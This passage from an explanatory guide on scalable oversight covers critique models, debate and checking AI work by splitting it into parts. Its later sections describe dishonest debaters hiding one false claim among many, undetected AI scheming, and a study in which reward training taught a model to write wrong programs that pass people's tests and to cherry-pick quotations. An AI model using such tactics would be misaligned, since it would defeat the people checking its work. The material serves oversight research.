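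Other quotations were misleading without their context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and its evidence included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review suggests that they are older, for example by mentioning that one is a college graduate, but those hints are scattered through the text. Ought describes this situation with probabilities:

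P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only a quotation, and not the full text, can reason well and still accept a false claim. Pooling the verdicts of several judges on that step doesn't help much, because they all see the same quotation.

#### Why judges rejected true claims

Ought also examined 12 true claims that failed. For six of them, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. In one case, a reviewer showed that he liked a film through a long, sympathetic account of what its heroine goes through, without saying in any single sentence that the film was good. In eight of the 12 cases, the experts had made a mistake in the claim or its evidence, so the judges may have been right to reject what they saw.

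Ought lists several other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote the arguments, and they chose claims that suited trees of this depth. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Many people judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgements when people said this had influenced them.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with people. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In a later comment, Wei Dai called the results inconclusive and asked whether more were coming. By then, Ought had moved on to forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant.

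*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a related experiment in which people chose between two answers to a question about a passage they also couldn't see. Earlier work had found that short extracts from the passage made people more accurate. Adding arguments for both answers, followed by counter-arguments, didn't improve accuracy further. The judges saw the whole exchange, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can judge the steps separately.

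*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested a model that broke a question into subquestions and answered each one in isolation. This made its written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it gave a better account of how the model reached its answer. But the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, then repeated the same subquestion when it got no answer.

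#### Giving judges the full record

*Counsel* (2026) takes the opposite approach from Ought. AI judges flag suspected errors in the logs of AI agents, and people decide whether each flag is right. The AI judges see only what happened before each step, but people can read the entire log, which gives them the context to recognise a false alarm. To save work, people review only logs with at least one flag, so they won't find errors in logs without flags.

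#### Combining experts who each know one field

Some checkers can see all the material but understand only part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that are beyond any single expert. It uses complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer without giving the right one. For instance, a heart specialist might be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has.

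In the simplest case, a question has k possible answers and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the expert has a 1 in (k − 1) chance of ruling out that particular answer. The model's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × share of questions where the expert rules out the model's answer

With four possible answers, if experts rule out the model's answer 10% of the time, the model is wrong about 30% of the time. This is enough to estimate the model's overall accuracy, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer that an expert did not rule out is correct.

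#### Parts that remain hard to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions the assumption that one person can judge each part correctly. Suppose people want to know whether a new AI agent is secretly working against them, and one part of the problem is deciding how relevant a particular experiment is. Experts may disagree about this even when they consider it separately. Splitting is still useful if the smaller question is easier than the original one.

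Combining the verdicts is harder, because one doubt can affect many parts. If five separate arguments all cite the same experiment, misjudging its relevance could undermine all five. Someone who treats them as independent evidence will then be too confident in the conclusion.

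## Using machine critiques to find and fix the weak part

A checker with six functions or thirty claims in front of her still has to decide where to look first. A model can suggest a place by writing a critique, a comment that names a flaw and where it is. For the stone program, a critic might write that `calculate_minimum_moves` gives the wrong answer for piles of 3, 1 and 1 because it rounds the average down. The work then goes in four steps:

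1. The critic names the flaw and its place.
2. The checker confirms or rejects the critique, here by running the program on 3, 1 and 1.
3. She or a model rewrites that function and leaves the other five alone.
4. She compares the new version with the old one. It should print −1 for this input and still pass every test that the old version passed.

Suppose the critic also writes that `find_distances` fails when no road joins two piles. This is a false alarm, because the problem guarantees that the roads connect all the piles, but she has to reread the problem to find that out. A critic is useful if its correct comments save more time than its false alarms waste.

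### The first large study

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a story describes a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique was that it should mention the video game, and the rewritten summary mentioned Minecraft.

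In the main experiment, people read summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and listed as many flaws as they could. Some also saw eight critiques by the model, with duplicates removed and the ones it rated most helpful at the top, and could adopt a critique with one click and edit it. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six people worked on each question, one for each type of summary with and without critiques, and they had no time limit.

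People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were things the summary had left out, but people also found more serious ones.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which people found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
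| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The misleading summaries are the best test, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them. The writers judged almost the same share of the reported flaws valid with and without help, which suggests that people didn't list more flaws just by accepting bad critiques. Even with eight critiques to read, people missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

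The critiques saved hardly any time. People took up to about ten minutes without help, and those with critiques took slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down. Saunders and colleagues think the task was too easy to show a speed-up.

They also tested whether the model could use critiques to repair its own summaries. The largest models' rewrites were better than the originals. Rewrites based on a critique beat rewrites without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Generating eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better. Small models hardly improved their summaries, and did especially badly when they had to rewrite a summary whether or not it needed changes. This is a good reason to keep the original until someone has compared it with the rewrite.

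#### Flaws that a model does not state

A critic may be able to tell that an answer is bad without explaining why. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways. One used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, after people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

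Choosing summaries by the estimates gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The model therefore seems to have had information about flaws that its critiques left out. That information may not have identified specific flaws, however. The estimates could have been based on signs of a careless writer, for example, which suggest that a summary has something wrong with it but not what. The critiques did better than the estimates on two other tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a text.

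So a lack of critiques is weak evidence that a part is sound. A tool could also show the checker the model's estimate, so she knows to look more closely at a part even when the model can't name the flaw.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), examined critiques of code rather than summaries. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it or only sounded good.

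Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code without help and took about 50 minutes over each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues say this is because the contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and because some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

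Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, so the researchers also tested code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes. Raters preferred the model's critiques to people's in 63% of these cases, compared with more than 80% for inserted bugs. But people had already noticed every bug in this second set, so it doesn't measure how well a critic finds the natural bugs that people miss.

#### People working with the critic

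In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so their main contribution was to filter the list. Their reviews covered the serious problems much better than reviews by people alone, and about as well as CriticGPT's own. People working alone invented the fewest bugs and made the fewest trivial complaints, CriticGPT alone produced the most of both, and people working with it fell in between. According to AIwire's *Using AI to Fix AI* (2024), OpenAI found that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

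The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first person had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look slightly better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may have led some people to mark down a good answer. In about three-quarters of the cases where the critic reported a problem, the second person did not find a serious one.

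CriticGPT had a setting for how many comments it wrote, from about two to five on average. Longer lists of comments caught more bugs but contained more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best.

### When false alarms cost more than they save

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding whether to show a comment. In simpler notation:

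value of a comment = p·S − V − (1 − p)·F

The comment is worth showing if p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F), where p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the further harm from a false alarm, such as a needless change to working code.

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes of searching, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth checking only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. The table shows this for a critic's ten comments, listed from most to least certain. All the numbers are invented.

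| Comments | Correct | False | Minutes saved | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to false alarms | Net minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 20 | 10 | +60 |
| Next 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 50 | −50 |
| All 10 | 4 | 6 | 120 | 50 | 60 | +10 |

If the checker reads only the first four comments, she saves an hour. If she reads all ten, she finds one more bug but saves only ten minutes. Reading all ten is still better if the extra bug is serious. If she would lose eight hours later by missing it, reading the last six comments saves her 400 minutes. A correct comment can also waste time. For example, pointing out a typo in a private note might save one minute but take five to check.

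Critics have to become more precise as answers improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. If 20 parts in 100 are faulty, it raises 16 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If only 2 in 100 are faulty, about 14% of its alarms are correct, and, given the costs above, the checker would do better to ignore the critic.

A critique saves the most time when the flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. The comment about piles of 3, 1 and 1 is an example, because it includes an input to try. A comment that the whole algorithm "may be incorrect" saves no time, since the checker still has to work out whether there is a flaw and where it is.

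OpenAI applied this reasoning to the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They accepted more false alarms in order to catch more bugs for critics that only score a model's work during training, since no person has to read those false alarms. Letting the Codex reviewer read the whole codebase and run code helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

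Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of how many comments were right, since people can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one.

### People working with newer critics

Anthropic's code review tool uses several agents to look for bugs and check each other's findings before a person sees them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 84% of reviews of changes over 1,000 lines found issues, with 7.5 on average, and that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of all findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because this figure leaves out any that engineers ignored without marking. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the tool.

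Developers in a wider survey were less satisfied. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% reported that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. They also complained that comments were too long or complex (53%) and that there were too many (39%). Some found the comments hard or slow to verify.

A study of legal work had better results. Courts can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but only if the case meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement. The assistant alone was more accurate than people alone on every requirement, and people working with it were more accurate than either on most requirements. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation when they would have been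 right alone, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. The recommendations may have been easier to check because each covered only one requirement.

#### Looking only where the critic points

A critique can also draw attention away from faults it doesn't mention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some of them starting from a ChatGPT review that they could edit or extend. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), starting from ChatGPT's review was counterproductive because reviewers concentrated on the places it had commented on and overlooked problems elsewhere. The contractors who rarely added comments to CriticGPT's list may have done the same.

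Relying on a machine critique is dangerous when the critic points to the wrong place. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a very small test with one planted bug in each function. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, but for bugs that only someone who knew the field would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong interpolation method to calculate a rate. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data was sorted but accepted the method as correct, so running the same critic again would not have helped.

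A checker can reduce this risk by making a short list of the parts she doubts before she reads the critiques, though none of these studies tested that.

#### How good the critiques are

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split reviews of 82 scientific papers into individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 of these criticisms, some written by the journals' human reviewers and some by AI agents. The agents could read the papers' data and code and make at most five criticisms per paper.

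Between 82% and 86% of the AI criticisms were correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the correct AI criticisms were more often important. With GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer.

The AI reviewers were better at locating the problems people found than at identifying them. For 83% of the human criticisms, at least one of the three models commented on the same part of the paper, but for only 46% did one make the same criticism. A checker might therefore examine a part that an AI commented on even if she rejects the comment.

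About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched none from the human reviewers, and 82% of these were correct. Criticisms from different AI reviewers also overlapped more often, in 21% of pairs compared with 3% for human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would. Wrong criticisms most often came from a poor grasp of a specialist field's methods, losing track of material across long files, and treating minor issues as serious.

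### Judging a critique instead of the answer

People who can't judge an answer may be able to judge a critique of it or, if that is too hard, a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. In their study, a critique is a reasoned comparison of two answers with a verdict on the right answer. At the next level, someone reads two critiques and the original answers, then gives a new verdict.

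Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the human effort required. A verdict on two critiques takes about as much effort as five separate answers, so the fairest comparison is between that verdict and the majority vote of five people.

| Exam questions | One person's answer | Comparing two answers | Comparing two critiques | Majority of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
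| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Comparing critiques did better than the majority vote every time, but by only 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points, or one to six questions in each set of 64. People usually needed less time at the higher levels. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 18 minutes to 10, but in mathematics it rose slightly.

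The researchers then replaced the earlier participants with AI models, on questions that were harder for people than for the models. With the larger model, people's accuracy in mathematics was 44% alone, 69% when they compared two of its answers, 70% when they compared two of its critiques, and 66% when they compared critiques of critiques. Across the four combinations of model and subject, moving from answers to critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, and moving on to critiques of critiques lowered it in three of the four. Most of the benefit came from seeing the model's answers, and there is little evidence here for going beyond one level of critique.

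### Choosing between candidate repairs

Once a checker has confirmed a flaw, a model can offer her several repairs to choose from. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice between answers to questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw the two answers it rated most likely, each with a short explanation, and could choose one or give their own.

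People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. Shi and colleagues cite this result as a sign that people rely too much on a model's answers where their own judgement is most needed. However, the people helped by the model didn't get worse on the questions it had got wrong, unlike people who read ChatGPT's wrong explanations of factual claims.

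Explanations are a poor basis for choosing between two repairs if both sound reasonable. With programs, the checker can look for an input on which the repairs give different results. Suppose one repair of the stone program prints −1 for uneven piles and another rounds the average up instead of down. Both give the same result for piles of 2, 2 and 2, but they differ for 3, 1 and 1. The checker then only has to work out the right answer for that one case. If both repairs are wrong, she has to reject both.

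### Repairing the step that fails

A flaw in one answer may come from a step that will fail again on the next one. In that case it makes sense to repair the procedure. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, did this for Ought's Elicit, which answers questions about scientific papers. Here a developer took the place of the critic and worked in a loop:

1. Split the task into a few steps that a model can do.
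2. Run the steps on papers for which the right answers are known.
3. Measure how many answers are right.
4. For each wrong answer, look at what went into and came out of every step to find the one that failed.
5. Split that step further, rewrite its instructions or give it more context, then measure again.

The original system picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, then answered from that paragraph. When asked whether a medical trial had used a placebo, it was wrong about 14 trials, all of which had used one. The first step was at fault, because the chosen paragraph had no evidence of a placebo in ten cases and mentioned one without describing it fully in the other four.

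The developers replaced it with two methods. In the first, the model identified the groups in each trial and checked whether any had received a placebo. In the second, it answered the question for every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and the record of the steps showed that almost all of the gain came from the second method.

| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
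|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-technology papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

To find which step caused the errors on the question about following the treatment, the developers gave the answering step the right paragraphs by hand. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so better paragraph selection could add up to 24 points, and the remaining errors came from the answering step. Their improved selection raised accuracy to 61%, and adding worked examples to the answering step raised it to 70%.

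Measuring accuracy again after each change proved necessary. Adding a step to discard unneeded paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, and so did adding missing context to each paragraph. Both changes sound sensible, so a developer relying on intuition might have kept them.

The method also worked for questions about language technology papers. The developers reused the steps from the medical trials with new worked examples, which produced the gain in the last row of the table.

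Splitting wasn't always necessary. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first question, though its descriptions of the placebo were correct only 10% of the time. The system used a model from 2022 that could read only part of a paper at once, so current models would have less trouble with the step that failed most often.

The gains may also be somewhat too high. The mistake counts in Reppert and colleagues' diagnosis match those of the original system on the test papers, so they may have looked at some of those papers before finishing their repairs. They also had the right answers throughout, whereas someone checking a single new report has to find the failing step without them. If she expects many similar reports, she could first build a small set of solved cases.

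## When every part passes and the whole is still wrong

A critic can point to a faulty part only if one exists. An answer as a whole can be wrong even when every part is correct, or looks correct to the person checking it.

Suppose a model recommends that Calder Ferries, the invented company from earlier, buy two electric boats. A checker splits the recommendation into six parts and finds good support for each one:

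1. Demand: the route will carry 1.2 million passengers a year by 2030.
2. Price: the two boats cost £9 million.
3. Timetable: each boat can make 16 half-hour crossings in a 12-hour day.
4. Charging: each boat needs half an hour of charging after every crossing.
5. Savings: running costs, meaning fuel and crew, will fall by £600,000 a year.
6. Payback: at £600,000 a year, the boats pay for themselves in 15 years.

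The recommendation could still be wrong in all of these ways:

| Failure | In the ferry report | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A needed part is missing | The harbour needs a new power supply | The parts could all be true and the conclusion false |
| Two correct parts conflict | The timetable leaves too little time for charging | Two parts draw on the same time, money or data |
| The evidence is spread thinly | Ten small hints suggest that the boats will arrive late | Checkers keep answering "can't tell" |
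| A part needs judgement | Experts disagree about future electricity prices | Good checkers reach different verdicts on the same evidence |
| Errors share a cause | Three parts rely on one trial in calm water | One correction would change several parts |
| The split hides the flaw | "Running costs" leaves out new batteries | A word changes its meaning between parts |

### A needed part is missing

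If the new power supply costs £3 million, the boats take 20 years instead of 15 to pay for themselves. None of the six parts is about the harbour, so the checker has nothing to mark as wrong. People easily miss this kind of omission, as Ought found with its trees of claims about film reviews.

She can look for gaps by assuming that all six parts are true and asking how the recommendation could still be bad. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments that used a similar question. Two people argued for different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge, and each round picked out one claim to examine further. A dishonest debater could create a false impression using only true claims, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, and the honest debater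 could choose to argue about that.

Some omissions do more damage than others. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines which facts from a news article remain after AI models discuss it. Even when many remain, the result can mislead readers if the discussion has dropped a caveat, a constraint or opposing evidence. The researchers gave a model all the article's facts and those that remained, and asked whether the smaller set could seriously mislead someone. A checker who has the source could ask the same about a summary.

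### Two correct parts do not fit together

Sixteen half-hour crossings take eight hours, which fits into a 12-hour day. Sixteen charges take another eight hours, so each boat would need a 16-hour day. The timetable and the charging time are each reasonable on their own, and the checker can see the problem only by adding the hours together.

Any two of the six parts could conflict, so there are 15 pairs to compare. Someone who checks the parts one at a time makes none of these comparisons. For n parts, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. A report with 100 claims therefore has 4,950 pairs, and comparing them at a minute each would take more than 82 hours.

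Most pairs of parts have little to do with each other, so the checker can save time by noting what each part uses and supplies. In a program, one function might number the piles of stones from 0 while the next expects them to start at 1. Notes on each function's input and output would reveal the mismatch, and a test of the whole program might too. In a report, the checker should also note which resources the parts share. Searching for repeated numbers would not find the charging problem, because the 12-hour limit appears only in the timetable.

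If several people share the work, they can divide it so that someone sees every pair. For example, three people could check the ferry report as follows:

- The first reads parts 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- The second reads parts 1, 2, 5 and 6.
- The third reads parts 3, 4, 5 and 6.

This takes 12 readings instead of six, but every one of the 15 pairs has at least one reader.

Some conflicts involve more than two parts. Suppose three departments each plan to borrow £4 million and the company can borrow £10 million in total. Any two plans fit within the limit, but all three together exceed it. Six parts form 57 groups of two or more, so adding up all the borrowing once is much easier than checking each group.

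Correct facts can also appear in the wrong order. A text might correctly state that a captain complained about safety and that the company dismissed him, but reverse their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes an automatic checker for such errors. The checker separates events from lasting facts, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and checks both against a source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source.

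### The evidence is spread too thinly

Suppose the boatbuilder has a 50% chance of delivering late, and the checker finds ten small signs of trouble, such as a departing manager or a delayed set of accounts. Each sign is 1.5 times as likely if the boats will be late as if they will be on time. One sign alone raises the chance of late delivery to only 60%, so someone who judges each sign separately will probably dismiss all ten.

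To combine independent signs, the checker multiplies the odds:

odds after ten signs = 1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

The chance of a late delivery is now about 98%. A yes-or-no verdict on each sign would have lost this information. She should instead record how strongly each sign points towards or against a late delivery, or have one person read all the signs together.

But the calculation works only if the signs are independent. If all ten come from the same angry former employee, they may be little more evidence than a single sign, and the chance of a late delivery could still be close to 60%.

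### A part still needs judgement

Splitting the ferry report isolates the question of future electricity prices but doesn't answer it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls such questions "fuzzy", because they have no clear criteria for a right answer and experts may disagree. Some fuzzy questions are easy for people, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement is wrong in systematic ways. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

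The paper considers several ways to improve people's judgement. Organisers could choose and train the judges, ask AI agents to point out the important decisions in their work, or use the Delphi method, in which experts revise their opinions over several rounds. According to the paper, these will probably not be enough for the hardest questions. Splitting helps only if the parts of a question are easier to judge than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often this is true of AI safety questions. Researchers could test this on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people, by measuring how much splitting helps the non-experts.

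A checker doesn't always have to settle a disagreement. If the experts' different electricity prices give annual savings of between £500,000 and £700,000, the boats pay for themselves in 13 to 18 years. A company that would accept 20 years can go ahead without knowing which expert is right. If it needs its money back within 15 years, the decision depends on which expert is right, and averaging their estimates would hide that.

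### Errors in different parts share a cause

The crossing time, the charging time and the savings all come from the builder's test of the boats in calm water. If the boats use more power in rough weather, all three are wrong in the same direction, although each matches its source.

The 2026 paper on automated alignment gives a more serious example, in which AI agents write ten research papers that each offer some evidence that the next AI model is not "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are independent, together they are very reassuring. But they may all assume the same theory of how AI models behave.

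With invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the chance of scheming is still 50%:

chance of scheming = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

The true risk is about fifty times as high as it seemed, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

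The same paper lists three sources of shared error: AI agents with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research methods with the same assumptions. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two studies that use the same technique. Others appear only across a larger group of studies, even when no two of them seem related. Relying on a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but people would then have to trust whoever chose those papers.

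A checker can at least record the source, method and main assumptions of each part, then count parts that share a basis as one piece of evidence. For the ferry report, a second trial in rough water would help more than another careful reading of the first.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

A person may have good evidence that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it while testing debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges.

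For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the number is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to find out which.

#### How to hide one false claim among a thousand

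The same trick works with ordinary statements. To defend a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims prove F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. The other debater knows that one claim is wrong but not which.

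The dishonest debater can then split both claims in a similar way, using new statements. This produces four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Usually all 100 will pass, just as they would in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, debaters could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because honest ones could also be long and depend on every step. One honest argument already contained about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. They had not systematically tested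 whether other experts could find the flaws.

The honest debater could write out the whole argument for the judge, but this may be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is either small enough for them to find a single flaw by looking through it or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. A checker with strong outside evidence against a conclusion should therefore not accept it just because every step she checked was correct. She can ask for a different argument instead.

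#### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that don't require the honest side to find the flaw. One AI model, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim and has to show that its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one a person can judge.

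Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and also reports that exactly one is false, so the conclusion has no support even though each claim is probably true. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it splits that claim in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw. An estimator that gives unreasonable probabilities loses more, because an honest prover can identify whether they are too high or too low.

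This works under two main assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument correctly. The argument must also be stable, which means that small errors in the parts have only a limited effect on the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is, so a lower ρ is better.

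For example, suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight are wrong, there is no longer a majority in favour. If exactly two, chosen at random, are wrong each time, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 80 out of 120 studies. In a chain of ten steps, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong each time, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and ρ is 10. With 100 steps it would be 100.

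Fragile arguments also make training slower. With d rounds of splitting, the models need on the order of ρᵈ debates before they get a useful signal. For three rounds, that is roughly 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

The method rejects a true conclusion if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather lose some correct answers than approve false ones. They suggest using Lean for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and their own method for less exact claims.

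The result is a mathematical proof, not an experiment with people or trained models. It shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the right answers in advance. The computing power allowed for the estimator also grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time. The guarantee holds on average rather than for every question, and it assumes the person's final judgement is right. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

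People can use the idea without the full method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to code review, where a reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Several tests that check the same behaviour in different ways make a more stable argument than one long explanation of why the code must work.

### When the split hides the flaw

Whoever writes the parts can also hide a mistake in how one part uses another. The ferry report defines running costs as fuel and crew, and the savings of £600,000 a year are correct under that definition. The payback calculation treats the whole amount as money the company can keep. But the new boats need batteries costing £200,000 a year, which the definition leaves out. The company therefore saves £400,000 a year, and the boats take 22.5 years to pay for themselves.

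The checker can catch this by replacing the term with its definition wherever it appears. Once the sentence reads "Fuel and crew costs will fall by £600,000 a year, so the boats pay for themselves in 15 years", it is easier to ask about other costs. Barnes and Christiano had trouble with debaters who changed the meaning of their words when it suited them. For AI debaters, their remedy is to save a copy of the model whenever it makes a statement. The other side can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute.

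#### Answers trained to win approval

A model may learn to make mistakes that people overlook, even if nobody intends this. In their study of models that learned to mislead people, mentioned earlier, Wen and colleagues ran a pilot in which people judging programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. After the model was trained this way, people accepted more of its wrong programs, although they spent slightly longer on each program.

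The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test people wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the original model's mistake was in a short function called `check`, where people easily found it. The trained model's program had no functions of its own. It passed every test people wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original program passed 58.3%.

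This suggests that splitting such programs could help by restoring the structure that training removed. Splitting might help less with the study's other task, answering questions about long texts, where the trained model invented evidence or chose quotations selectively, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Checking each claim should expose an invented quotation, but real quotations chosen to mislead would pass.

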